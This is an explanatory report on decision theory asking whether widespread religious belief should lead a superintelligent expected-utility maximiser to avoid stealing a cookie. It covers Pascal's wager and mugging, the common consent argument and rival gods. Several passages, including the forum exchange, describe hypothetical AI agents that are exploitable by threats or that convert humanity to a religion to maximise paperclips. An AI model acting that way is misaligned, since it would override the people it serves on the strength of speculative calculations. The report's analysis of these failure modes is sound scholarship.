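# Whether weak evidence for a punishing god should move a superintelligent agent with unbounded utilities

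## The cookie jar argument and the decision theory it uses

The cookie jar argument is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what the outcome will be. An agent is about to steal a cookie from a jar. Many people believe in an omnipotent god who punishes theft, and their belief is some evidence, however weak, that such a god exists. If there is no limit to how bad a punishment can count, even a tiny probability multiplied by a huge loss seems to be reason enough to leave the cookie. The argument is related to Pascal's wager, according to which any chance of an infinite reward or punishment makes it rational to live as a believer.

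Most people would take the cookie, or leave it for reasons that have nothing to do with gods. The argument is more troubling for a superintelligent agent, meaning one that reasons and plans far better than any human, whatever its goals. A person who reaches an absurd result by multiplication can ignore it. But a program does not review its own code and correct what is unreasonable, as Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) pointed out in *Pascal's Mugging*. A machine coded to multiply and act on the product will do so even when the result is absurd.

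### The case and its premises

Set aside the ordinary reasons against theft. The owner will not miss the cookie, nobody will find out, and the agent has neither a reputation to protect nor any moral objection to stealing as such. Without this stipulation the case would be dull, since an agent with any ordinary reason worth more than a cookie would keep away from the jar anyway, god or no god. What is left is the possibility of a *theft-punishing god*, a hypothetical omnipotent being who would punish the agent for taking the cookie. The argument then runs:

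1. That many people believe in a theft-punishing god is evidence that one exists.
2. Given that evidence, the probability that one exists is above zero.
3. The punishment can be arbitrarily bad: for any loss, there is a greater one that the god could inflict and that the agent would count as worse.
4. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.
5. Therefore, the agent leaves the cookie.

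Premise 3 guarantees only that a bad enough punishment is possible. For 5 to follow, the agent must also give enough probability to a god who would actually inflict a punishment that bad, and leaving the cookie must carry no comparable danger. The numbers below meet the first condition by stipulation, since they attach one probability to a god with one fixed punishment. The second condition remains open for now.

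### From belief to a probability

Premises 1 and 2 rely on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is its probability before the agent takes a piece of evidence into account, and the *posterior probability* is its probability afterwards. Here the hypothesis is that a theft-punishing god exists, and the evidence is that many people believe in one. The prior is therefore the probability the agent would give such a god if it had never heard of religion but knew everything else it knows. Suppose this prior is 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion.

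The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Let it be 10. That would be the right figure if, for instance, widespread belief in a theft-punishing god had a 50 per cent chance of arising in a world that contained one and a 5 per cent chance in a world that did not. (Actual religious belief may deserve a much smaller figure.) Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

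posterior odds = 10 × 10⁻¹² / (1 − 10⁻¹²) ≈ 10⁻¹¹

Odds and probabilities are nearly equal when they are this small, so the posterior probability is about 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion. The god is ten times as probable as before but still almost certainly does not exist. Premise 1 is therefore a modest claim. Belief is evidence for the god as long as the likelihood ratio is greater than 1, and a person can accept that without becoming a believer.

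Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because ten times zero is zero. No quantity of religious belief would move an agent whose prior was exactly zero. The usual objection to such a prior is that the agent would have to keep the probability at zero even if the god appeared in front of it. Formal statements of Pascal's wager also make a nonzero prior a separate premise. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which the forum post *What reason is there not to accept Pascal's Wager?* reproduces, rationality requires a probability for God that is positive and not infinitesimal (smaller than every ordinary positive number).

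### From a probability to a choice

Decision theorists usually break a choice into acts, states and outcomes, as the online introduction *Decision Theory FAQ* explains. Acts are what the agent can do now, states are the ways the world might be that affect the result, and each act has an outcome in each state. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Let the cookie be worth 1 and the punishment be worth −10¹⁵. Leaving the cookie is worth 0 whatever is true about gods.

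| | A theft-punishing god exists | No theft-punishing god exists |
|---|---|---|
| Take the cookie | 1 − 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Leave the cookie | 0 | 0 |

"10¹⁵ cookies" means a harm a quadrillion times as bad for the agent as one cookie is good. Losing a quadrillion actual cookies would not be that bad, because most of them would go stale. The FAQ makes the same distinction with money. For someone who has nothing, a million dollars might have a utility of 1,000 and three million a utility of only 1,500.

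The choice of states also matters, because comparing acts within each state can mislead when the act affects how likely the states are. In another of the FAQ's examples, someone wonders whether to steal a coat, and the states are "charged with theft" and "not charged". Stealing comes out ahead in each state, since even a thief in jail has the coat, but it also makes the charge more likely. "Punished" and "not punished" would be bad states for the cookie case for the same reason. But whether a god exists does not depend on what the agent does with the jar, so the same probability applies to both rows of the table.

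*Expected utility* is the sum, over the possible outcomes of an act, of each outcome's probability times its value to the agent. The essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* illustrates the idea with a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. If the agent cares only about money, and values each dollar equally, the bet is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, and the agent accepts it. For the cookie, write p for the probability of the god and L for the size of the punishment:

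take the cookie: p × (1 − L) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − pL

leave the cookie: 0

Taking the cookie is the worse act when 1 − pL is below zero, so the decision rule is to **leave the cookie if the probability p times the punishment L exceeds 1**. With the posterior of 10⁻¹¹ and the punishment of 10¹⁵, the product is 10⁴, so taking one cookie carries an expected loss of 10,000 cookies.

All of these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the prior of a theft-punishing god, and it is not clear how anyone would. But they show how far the values could change without changing the agent's choice. At this punishment the break-even probability is 10⁻¹⁵, so the posterior could be ten thousand times smaller before the agent became indifferent between taking and leaving. With the posterior held at 10⁻¹¹, any punishment worse than 10¹¹ cookies is enough to deter the agent.

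A punishment of 10¹⁵ is finite, and the calculation just given needs only a scale of value that reaches down that far. Premise 3 goes further by assuming an *unbounded* scale, which lacks a best outcome, a worst outcome, or both. The cookie argument needs a scale that is unbounded below, so that for any loss there is a greater one. The argument can then still work against a more sceptical agent. If the agent lowers its probability to 10⁻³⁰, a punishment of 10³¹ restores the verdict, provided that the probability stays the same as the punishment grows. But such a scale also creates a problem. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, Peter de Blanc (2009) used assumptions he thought mostly plausible to show that unbounded utility can leave the expected utility of every policy undefined.

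According to the FAQ, there is near-universal agreement that an agent should maximise expected utility once every outcome has a probability. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* repeats a familiar reason, the law of large numbers: over enough trials, average results approach the expected value. This is a good reason to take the coin bet many times, but it gives very little support for applying the same rule to the cookie. The coin tosses are independent, whereas the existence of a god is a single fact, the same for the first cookie as for the millionth. An agent that stole a cookie every day for a billion years would either get away with every theft or be in trouble for all of them, so the results would not average out.

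A better reason comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Their theorem applies to a single choice as much as to a long series. It doesn't settle whether the conditions are reasonable when the probabilities are as small as 10⁻¹¹, and someone who wants to reject premise 4 will probably have to reject one of those conditions.

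Oddly, the evidence from religious belief doesn't change the agent's choice in this example. If the agent had never heard of religion and had only its prior, the expected loss would be 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,000 cookies, and it would still leave the cookie. Religious belief raises the expected loss to 10,000 cookies. On these probabilities, the evidence changes the choice only if the punishment is between 10¹¹ and 10¹² cookies, where the posterior is large enough to stop the agent but the prior is not. For any worse punishment, premise 1 seems to be unnecessary.

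The evidence starts to matter once the agent considers a *rival god*, a hypothetical omnipotent being who would punish it for leaving the cookie. If the two gods have equal priors and equal punishments, the losses cancel, and only evidence can favour one act over the other. The online post *Could an AI be Religious?* contains nearly this argument. In the discussion below the post, its author concedes that simplicity alone cannot settle the matter, because the hypothesis that some set of actions leads to an infinite outcome is no more complex than the hypothesis that the opposite set does, but answers that the existence of religions is imperfect evidence for one side. The example given is a machine that wants only paperclips, assigns Catholicism a probability of 0.05 per cent, and starts converting humanity in the hope of an infinite supply.

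### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal set out his wager in the *Pensées*. If God exists, the believer gains an infinite reward; if not, the believer has lost a finite amount of pleasure and effort. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's formal version, wagering for God has infinite utility if God exists, and the other three outcomes have finite utilities whose exact values don't matter. Any ordinary positive probability times infinity is infinity, so wagering for God has infinite expected utility, while wagering against God has only finite expected utility.

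Evidence matters in Pascal's calculation only for keeping the probability above zero, since one chance in ten and one chance in a trillion give the same infinite product. The punishment in the cookie case is finite, so a tenfold difference in probability makes a tenfold difference in expected loss, and evidence could therefore matter. The cookie argument also has a more modest conclusion, because the agent only has to avoid taking a cookie, whereas Pascal wanted his reader to take up a religious life and try to believe.

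Pascal's mugging is the finite version of the wager, in which the vast stakes a stranger claims without evidence outweigh the tiny probability that the claim is true. Yudkowsky named it in 2007. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this arrow notation for very large numbers, 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

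Yudkowsky worried about agents that assign priors by simplicity, so that a hypothesis is less probable if the shortest program describing it is longer. A very short program can describe an enormous number, so the size of the threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. An agent that weighs the two against each other will give in to the threat.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version in the journal *Analysis* in 2009 that replaces the threat with a promise. As *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* retells it, the mugger first asks how likely he is to keep his word on any deal he might offer. The victim says one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks for 20 now in return for 100 quadrillion tomorrow, which gives the victim an expected gain of 100 − 20 = 80. This works because the mugger learns the probability before he sets the payoff. Premise 3 of the cookie argument allows a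 similar move, since whoever presents the argument can wait for the agent's probability and then describe a god whose punishment is large enough.

The closest published case to the cookie jar may be one that mhampton, in *mhampton's Shortform*, calls a reverse mugging. A stranger points out an apple tree on Pascal's daily route, says the apples are worth $5 and belong to him, and announces that he will create and kill 3^^^3 people if Pascal takes any. As in the cookie jar case, the agent only has to refrain from a small theft, but here the person giving the warning is the one who would carry it out. The philosopher Saul Smilansky discusses an all-powerful God who forbids stealing and punishes it severely in *Reversing Pascal*, but his argument starts from people who firmly believe in that God, which the agent at the jar does not.

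The cookie case differs from the muggings in its evidence. A mugger has only his word and an obvious motive to lie. The agent at the jar has the testimony of many people, most of whom have never heard of it and want nothing from it. A sceptic might answer that stories of divine punishment spread because they keep other people honest. If so, the likelihood ratio should be lower, perhaps much lower, but not necessarily as low as 1.

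Nobody is threatening the agent, either, so it lacks one of the better reasons for refusing a mugger, which is that a known policy of refusal gives muggers less reason to approach. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that an agent that gives in to such threats can expect more of them, since anyone could control it by naming a big enough number. Yudkowsky wondered whether his unwillingness to pay came from an instinct against being exploited. A policy about cookies has no similar deterrent effect, because it doesn't make a theft-punishing god less likely to exist.

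## How much evidence religious belief gives for a god who punishes theft

Belief in a god who punishes theft is evidence for that god if the belief is more likely to arise when the god exists than when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of 10 used so far was only an illustration, and the real ratio may be quite different.

This reasoning is known as the *argument from common consent*, or *consensus gentium*, which infers that God exists from the fact that most people think so. A character in Plato's *Laws* appeals to it, and Cicero, Seneca and Calvin all accepted some version. It fails as a proof, since most people can be wrong. But the cookie argument needs no more than the modest claim that the philosopher Thomas Kelly examines in *Consensus Gentium* (2011), that widespread belief is significant evidence for God which other evidence may still outweigh.

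### Why other people's beliefs count

People often treat one another's beliefs as evidence. In one of Kelly's examples, someone who thinks the recycling goes out tomorrow sees the neighbours' bins on the kerb and changes their mind, since the neighbours have probably read a notice that this person missed. John Stuart Mill called such evidence second-hand and thought that a serious thinker should consider the reasons behind the belief instead. Kelly answers that someone who has all the reasons may still have misjudged them. If nine people separately work out a sum and get the same answer, a tenth person who gets a different answer should suspect that she made a mistake, even if she is the best mathematician of the ten.

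However, a belief is not evidence to someone who knows that people would hold it whether or not it was true. Kelly imagines framing a butler so well that everybody reasonably believes he is guilty. For the person who framed him, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the plot would have convinced them whether or not he was guilty.

Linda Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, gives another argument from common consent. She argues that we cannot live a normal life without a basic trust in our own faculties, and that consistency requires us to have the same trust in other people's. As *Should We Grant Epistemic Trust to Others?* reconstructs her argument, many people's belief in God is then a reason for me to believe too. This may be enough to show that an agent should not ignore believers. But it doesn't establish how probable God's existence is,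 and the same trust extends to people who believe in no god or in a different one. An agent can also trust people's faculties in general and still give a particular belief less weight after learning how they formed it.

### Why believers are not independent witnesses

Suppose that each believer carries a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, so that one person's belief is barely evidence at all. If the believers are independent, their ratios multiply, and 10,000 of them give

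1.01^10,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁴³

About 2,800 such believers would raise the running prior of one in a trillion to even odds, and the world contains billions. Braddock (2023), in *Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism*, estimates that around 90 per cent of people believe in a "High God", a supreme being who created or governs all of reality. If the multiplication were right, the agent at the jar should be almost certain that a god who punishes theft exists.

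One mistake is to count only the believers. Suppose each person has a 90 per cent chance of believing if there is no god and a 90.9 per cent chance if there is one. Each believer then multiplies the odds of a god by 1.01, and each non-believer multiplies them by 9.1/10, or 0.91. Among 10,000 independent people, 9,000 believers and 1,000 non-believers together favour *no* god by about 116 to 1, because 90 per cent is the share of believers to expect if there is no god. The result depends entirely on how much belief the agent expected in each case, and a difference of less than one percentage point is enough to turn near-certainty that there is a god into evidence against one.

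The more serious mistake is to assume that believers formed their beliefs independently. *The Common Consent Argument*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a case in which 19 people report a rare bird on the Thames and one person fails to see it. That person would be pig-headed to dismiss the other reports. But if 18 of the 19 never looked at the river and only heard about the bird from the nineteenth, there is only one sighting. Kelly makes the same point with students who copy an answer from a classmate, and considers lack of independence the best objection to the common consent argument. He adds that nobody thinks the case for Islam would be stronger if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high.

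Most people do get their religion from their parents, and their parents got it the same way. If everyone within a tradition copied it perfectly from one source, then only the number of sources would matter:

| Independent sources behind 10,000 believers | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁴³ |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.01 |

Real believers are partly independent sources of evidence. Kelly points out that isolated peoples arrived at recognisably religious beliefs separately, and that someone who learns a belief in childhood can abandon it later. Braddock goes further, using the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's distinction between relying on a source blindly and relying on it with some critical judgment. A student who copies a classmate's answer because it makes mathematical sense to her, and because the classmate is good at maths, adds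 some evidence that the answer is right. Braddock thinks most adult believers are like this student.

For evidence he cites a survey by Frank Sulloway and Michael Shermer, who asked a random sample of about 1,000 Americans why they did or did not believe in God. The believers' most common reasons were the design, beauty or complexity of the world (28.6 per cent) and the experience of God in everyday life (20.6 per cent). Only 7.2 per cent said they had been raised to believe. These answers are weak evidence about what causes belief, since people brought up in a religion learn its reasons along with its conclusions. The most common reason also gives the agent little new evidence, because the running prior already takes in everything the agent knows apart from religion, including how orderly the universe is. The millions of people who find that order impressive are all observing the same universe,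 so the agent mainly learns from them how human beings react to it.

Braddock also argues that people are naturally disposed to believe in powerful, all-knowing beings who care about morality, and that the belief therefore does not trace back to a few prophets. Psychologists have found that children in different cultures tend to see the world as the work of a designer. But if everyone shares this disposition, their beliefs still have a common source. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with observing that two people who are certain to respond to the same evidence in the same way provide only one piece of evidence, even if they have never met.

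The number of believers can't settle how much evidence their belief provides, because that also depends on how likely people would be to believe if the god didn't exist. The probability of widespread belief given a theft-punishing god cannot exceed 1. So if widespread belief has at least a 10 per cent chance of arising without such a god, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, whether there are ten thousand believers or ten billion.

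### Explaining belief without a god

Braddock describes a prominent explanation for these beliefs by the psychologist Ara Norenzayan. People in a small group know one another, so a cheat soon gets a reputation. After farming spread, groups became too large for this to work well. Norenzayan argues that groups whose members believed in powerful, all-knowing gods who watched them and punished cheating cooperated better, and so outcompeted other groups and passed on their beliefs. If he is right, belief in gods who punish theft is common partly because it reduces theft.

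Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues tested part of this theory in *Moralistic Gods, Supernatural Punishment and the Expansion of Human Sociality* (*Nature*, 2016). They had 591 people in eight communities allocate coins between two cups, one for a distant stranger of the same religion and the other for the player or a local fellow believer. A private die roll was supposed to decide where each coin went, so a player could cheat without anyone knowing. People who described their god as more punishing and better informed about human behaviour put more coins in the stranger's cup. This is what the theory predicts, but the study is correlational and cannot show that such beliefs made large societies possible.

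Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues (2019) tried to test that historical claim in *Complex Societies Precede Moralizing Gods Throughout World History*, also in *Nature*. They coded records of 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years, using 51 measures of social complexity and four of supernatural enforcement of morality. Belief in moralising gods tended to appear after the large increases in complexity, usually once a society had passed about a million people. On this evidence, the belief could not have caused the growth, although it might have helped hold large societies together afterwards.

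Bret Beheim and colleagues (2021), Norenzayan among them, reanalysed the data in *Treatment of Missing Data Determined Conclusions Regarding Moralizing Gods*. They showed that the original analysis had treated missing information about moralising gods as if it meant that a society had none. Early societies often left no writing, so belief in such gods would seem to begin late even if people had held it much earlier. Without that assumption the reported order no longer held, and Whitehouse's team retracted the paper. They published a revised analysis in *Religion, Brain & Behavior* in 2022 and again concluded that social complexity generally came first.

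Whether belief in punishing gods came before or after large societies matters less for the cookie argument than for historians. The belief should become common even without a real god if it helps societies grow, or if large societies tend to develop it for some other reason. Either explanation raises the probability of belief without a god and so lowers the likelihood ratio. The dispute does show, however, that nobody has a well-confirmed account of how the belief spread.

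### The theist's reply

Explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it. Braddock quotes the philosopher C. Stephen Evans, who argues that if God guided evolution, an evolved tendency to believe in God may be how God chose to make himself known. Assuming that the process was unguided would amount to assuming that there is no God.

This is a good reply to someone who claims that psychology has shown belief to be false, but it does less to raise the likelihood ratio. If natural causes would produce about as much belief without God as with him, the belief is poor evidence even if God did cause it. Kelly adds that a plausible rival explanation can remove much of the support for a hypothesis before anyone has independent evidence for the rival. He doubts the explanations that Freud and Marx gave, however.

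Braddock therefore has to argue that natural causes would probably not have produced so much belief. He thinks cultural history is full of accidents, such as the disappearance of Zeus worship, and that without God it could easily have led humanity to other kinds of religion or to none. People who believe in karma also expect wrongdoing to have consequences, so that belief could have supported cooperation without a supreme god. Even if Norenzayan's theory is correct, a god who wanted people to know him would be an additional cause of belief, so the belief is still more likely with God than without.

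That last point seems right, and it is a reason to think the ratio is above 1. But the argument from accident does not fit well with Braddock's defence of independence. The stronger the natural disposition towards a High God, the less surprising it is that scattered peoples came to believe in one. Braddock could reply that the disposition is more likely if God exists, as he has argued elsewhere. But then the evidence is one fact about human minds, and billions of separate believers add very little to it.

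Meierding (1998), an earlier defender of the argument, suggests in *The Consensus Gentium Argument* that there is a 30 per cent chance that most people would believe in an all-powerful, all-knowing being if there were one, and a 10 per cent chance if there were not. That makes the ratio 3. He arrives at the 10 per cent partly by arguing that false religion should die out, because unanswered prayers would discourage believers and tribes that waited for divine help would lose to tribes that did not. But a false belief can survive if it makes people more honest with one another, and Norenzayan's theory describes such a belief.

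Meierding objects that theories like this are circular here, because scholars devised them already knowing how many people believe. The objection is partly right, since it is easy to find reasons why an outcome was likely once it has happened. An agent should be careful not to overestimate, in hindsight, how likely people would be to believe if there were no god. The objection applies less to Purzycki's coin game, which measured people's behavior and did not start from the number of believers.

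### Whether believers mean it

The agent observes what people say they believe and how they behave, and it has to infer from this whether they believe, which this section has so far assumed. In *Meta-atheism* (2009), Georges Rey proposes that many Western adults who know some standard science and sincerely claim to believe in God are deceiving themselves, and that at some level they think the claim is false. He compares them to devoted parents who exaggerate their child's talents even to themselves. He also quotes Mill's remark that hardly one Christian in a thousand judges his own conduct by the laws of the New Testament.

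In *Reversing Pascal*, Smilansky observes that many people who profess to believe in an all-knowing God who severely punishes theft, lying and adultery nevertheless do these things repeatedly. Yet very few drivers speed when they can see a police car. An adulterer will go to great trouble to hide an affair from a spouse, but will have the affair even while professing that God sees it. Smilansky thinks weakness of will and irrationality explain some of this but not most of it, because the same people show plenty of self-control and good sense when another person might catch them. He concludes that many of the offenders do not really believe, or believe only weakly.

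Critics have replied that he asks too much of religious people, who can sincerely believe in God while being undecided about hell, or be committed to their faith while having a good deal of doubt. His prison statistics don't add much support either, since some religious prisoners may have offended only once and others may have converted in prison. This is a reasonable defence of believers' honesty, but it does little to support the cookie argument, because if people are sincere about God but unsure about punishment, their belief is much weaker evidence for a god who punishes theft than for God.

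Insincerity brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, because people have social reasons to profess a religion whether or not it is true. Suppose that social pressure alone has a 40 per cent chance of making profession widespread, with or without the god. Suppose also that, when it does not, the chance of widespread profession is 50 per cent with the god and 5 per cent without, the figures that gave the earlier ratio of 10. The overall chance is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 with the god and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43 without, so the ratio falls from 10 to about 1.6. If Rey is right, it may fall further, since an agent that gives weight to people's beliefs should also give weight to the ones they do not admit to. But his claim covers only Western adults with some scientific education, and most of the world's believers are not in that group.

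### Some god, or a god who punishes this theft

Braddock chooses the High God because more people believe in one than in any more detailed god. Christians and Muslims together make up about 55 per cent of the world's population, well short of 90 per cent. But a god who created or governs the universe need not care whether anyone steals cookies. Evidence for a High God supports the cookie argument only to the extent that such a god would be likely to punish this theft with a penalty of something like 10¹⁵ cookies.

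Where religions contradict one another, most of them must be wrong. People can therefore easily form false beliefs about gods, which is another reason to expect them to believe even if no god exists. Disagreement weakens the evidence less in the case of theft, because prohibitions on stealing are more common across religions than particular dietary laws are. Religions differ more about what happens to the thief. Many Christians expect God to forgive those who repent, as Smilansky acknowledges, and a believer in karma may expect theft to have consequences without any god imposing them. Very few believers teach that stealing one cookie, which nobody will miss, earns a punishment a quadrillion times as bad as the cookie is good. In the Sulloway and Shermer survey, only 1 per cent said they believed because God accounts for good and avenges evil.

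Meierding's more detailed calculation shows how much difference this can make. He divides the possibilities into a benevolent all-powerful god, an all-powerful god who is not benevolent, gods of limited power, and no gods. A god who would inflict such a punishment for a cookie seems to belong with the second, though some believers in hell would disagree. Starting with an equal probability of 25 per cent for each, he tries three sets of illustrative likelihoods for the fact that most people believe in an all-powerful god:

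| | Benevolent god | Non-benevolent god | Limited gods | No gods | Non-benevolent god afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 35% |
| Second set | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Third set | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 25% |

In the second and third sets, widespread belief shifts probability from atheism to the benevolent god and leaves the probability of the non-benevolent god unchanged. The non-benevolent god becomes more probable only in the first set, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

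This result depends heavily on the equal starting probabilities. An agent that begins almost certain that there are no gods should compare the non-benevolent god mainly with the "no gods" column, which gives ratios of 35, 5 and 1.5.

Thieves who prosper are evidence against a god who strikes thieves down on the spot, but not against one who waits until after death. If the agent had initially divided its probability equally between the two, seeing thieves live comfortably would rule out the first and roughly halve the total probability of a theft-punishing god. It would be odd, though, for a god who wanted to prevent theft to hide the penalty, since a penalty nobody can see deters fewer people. Smilansky notes that delay may give believers who sin an illusion of security. The running prior already includes this evidence, so the agent should not count it again.

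### The range of defensible ratios

This evidence seems to support a ratio of about 35 at most. A ratio that high requires the chance that a godless world would come to believe in an all-powerful god to be as low as 1 per cent, which is hard to accept given what psychologists have found about human dispositions and cooperation. A ratio very close to 1 is defensible if natural causes would have produced nearly the same beliefs anyway, or if the belief mainly supports gods who would forgive the thief. The ratio could even be slightly below 1. A ratio between 1 and 3 is probably the easiest to defend, and the running example's ratio of 10 is generous.

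The running prior alone is enough to make the agent leave the cookie, so none of these ratios changes its choice, at least until it considers rival gods. A ratio of 35 only raises the expected loss to 35,000 cookies.

The prior is far less certain than the likelihood ratio. An agent that had never heard of religion would have no obvious way to decide whether a theft-punishing god deserved a probability of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻³⁰, which differ by a factor of 10²⁴. Moving the likelihood ratio from one end of its range to the other changes the posterior by only a factor of 35. For the punishment used throughout this report, the choice of ratio affects what the agent does only if its prior is between about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁵. An agent with a prior of 10⁻²⁰ takes the cookie even at the highest ratio, 35.

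## Gods who would punish leaving the cookie

So far the agent has assumed that taking the cookie might be punished and that leaving it is safe. Pascal likewise considered only one God and one way to please him. The French philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed the wager by remarking that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* dates the remark to 1746. If an infinite reward makes Christianity worth any sacrifice, it does the same for Islam, and nobody can fully adopt both. This is the *many-gods objection*. The philosopher J. L. Mackie later added Anabaptists, Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin to the list.

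Diderot's remark does not help the atheist much. Craig Duncan (2018) points out in *The Many-Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that if the table includes both a Christian and a Muslim god, both religions have infinite expected utility and unbelief still has only finite expected utility. Critics therefore added a god who saves only sceptics. Duncan credits the philosopher Jeff Jordan with tracing this reply to Leslie Stephen in 1898, and finds a similar thought in David Hume, who wrote that a god offended by human folly would have reason to indulge only the philosophical sceptics.

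James Cargile (1966), in *Pascal's Wager*, showed how easy it is to invent more gods. For each real number *x*, there might be a god who likes contemplating *x* more than any other activity. There would be more of these gods than there are whole numbers, and none of them has any worshippers. The rival god at the jar is a similar invention. No church teaches that an omnipotent being punishes people for leaving cookies where they are, but the idea is not contradictory, so an agent that avoids probabilities of zero must give it some chance.

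### How the two gods cancel

Two omnipotent beings with opposite wishes cannot both get their way, so at most one of them exists. If the rival's punishment is also 10¹⁵, the table gains a column:

| | Theft-punishing god | Rival god | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the cookie | 1 − 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the cookie | 0 | −10¹⁵ | 0 |

If the theft-punishing god has probability p, the rival has probability q, and either would impose a punishment of size L, then taking the cookie is worth 1 − pL and leaving it is worth −qL. The agent should therefore **leave the cookie if (p − q) × L exceeds 1**. This is the earlier rule with p − q in place of p.

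If both gods have a prior of 10⁻¹² and the agent has never heard of religion, one god adds an expected loss of 1,000 cookies to taking the cookie, and the other adds the same loss to leaving it. These losses cancel, so the agent takes the cookie for its own value. When the only god was the one who punishes taking, the same prior was enough to make the agent leave it.

Now let the agent learn that many people believe in a theft-punishing god. With the running likelihood ratio of 10, that god's probability rises to 10⁻¹¹. The rival's stays at 10⁻¹² if such belief is no more likely to arise under the rival than under no god at all. The balance in favour of leaving the cookie is

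(10⁻¹¹ − 10⁻¹²) × 10¹⁵ = 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000

or 8,999 after subtracting the pleasure of the cookie. Religious belief, which earlier only made a large expected loss larger, now changes what the agent does. It does not even have to be good evidence. With equal priors, any likelihood ratio above 1.001 is enough.

### Why the rival's probability matters

Some critics of Pascal have claimed that a rival god defeats the wager if its probability is above zero. Duncan calls this the ambitious version of the objection and thinks it fails, though it looks right with infinite stakes because the size of a positive probability then makes no difference. He imagines an urn with one white ball and 999,999 black ones. One lottery ticket pays out if a black ball is drawn, and another pays out if the white ball is drawn. Everyone would prefer the first ticket if the prize were a million dollars, and it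 would be absurd to stop caring which ticket one had because the prize had become infinite.

Duncan's solution is to represent salvation by an arbitrarily large finite number. One religious option then beats another if its god is more probable by more than a tiny threshold, which is the ordinary stakes divided by that number. The cookie case has the same structure, with one cookie as the ordinary stake and a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵. A rival god with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would make leaving the cookie worse by only a quadrillionth of a cookie, so the mere possibility of such a god doesn't justify stealing it.

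Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, defend the wager without giving up endless rewards. In the usual decision table, each religion has some chance of infinite gain and some chance of infinite loss, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. They think the fault lies in the arithmetic, not the wager. Someone offered either a 0.999999 chance of heaven or a 0.000001 chance of the same heaven should obviously choose the better chance. So they give each afterlife a finite amount of happiness or suffering per year, multiply by its probability, and let the number of years grow until the ratios between the options stabilize.

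Their example is a man called Peter, who divides his belief among eight worldviews. He gives atheism 50 per cent, and it is his best choice for the first hundred years. After 10,000 years Buddhism is tied for best with a view loosely based on Plato, and after 100 trillion years Buddhism alone is best. But in this simplified example even the Buddhist afterlife eventually ends, and from then on Islam is the best choice, although Peter gives it only 3 per cent. Mormonism and Hinduism also have 3 per cent each and offer endless afterlives, but in the example the Muslim hell is twice as painful.

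When the rewards and punishments are equal, however, the ranking depends only on probability. Jackson and Rogers accept that someone who found a sceptic's heaven probable enough should remain an atheist, but they expect most people to find some religion more probable. They seem right that an agent should include rival gods in the calculation and work out how much weight to give them. But the agent has to supply the probabilities, and if it has just invented a god, it has no obvious probability to assign to that god.

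### The exchange about a religious machine

The forum discussion *Could an AI be Religious?* centered on this difficulty. It gave the example of a paperclip-making machine that starts converting people to Catholicism. One objection was that religion is not special, since a programmer can tell a machine to count anything as infinitely valuable. The author replied that the machine's goal could be ordinary. It might just count paperclips, while its model of the world predicted that converting humanity would produce infinitely many of them. Its designers would have trouble foreseeing this because nobody had put an infinity into its goal.

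The critic answered that many other beliefs also predict infinities, and that Catholicism, because it makes many detailed claims, should be less probable than a simpler belief that does the same. The author asked whether the critic had a particular belief in mind, such as an appeal to whoever might be simulating our universe, or meant that religions were no more probable than beliefs picked at random. The author then conceded that simplicity cannot favour a set of actions over its opposite, and appealed to the existence of religions instead. Elsewhere, the author called religion weak and partly contradictory evidence about morality, and thought that taking it seriously would lead to conclusions very different from those of most traditional religions.

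The critic is right that each claim added to a creed makes it less probable, since the claim could be false. But an agent deciding whether to take the cookie needs only the total probability of all the gods who would punish taking it and the total for all those who would punish leaving it, so it doesn't have to choose a creed. Catholicism adds something to the first total even if it is extremely improbable, as does every other religion whose god punishes theft.

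The other objection, that enormous stakes are not unique to religion, is harder to answer. If a simple god with no followers can threaten as much as the god of a major religion, the agent must include both in its calculation. The author in effect answers that gods without followers come in opposite pairs and cancel, so only the gods of religions affect the decision. But the gods in each pair cancel only if they are equally probable.

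### Whether the priors are equal

A simplicity prior of the kind that worried Yudkowsky typically halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes it. Suppose the rival god's description contains an extra "not" and is therefore one digit longer than the theft-punishing god's. The rival's prior is then 5 × 10⁻¹³, and the agent leaves the cookie by a margin of about 500, even without evidence from religion.

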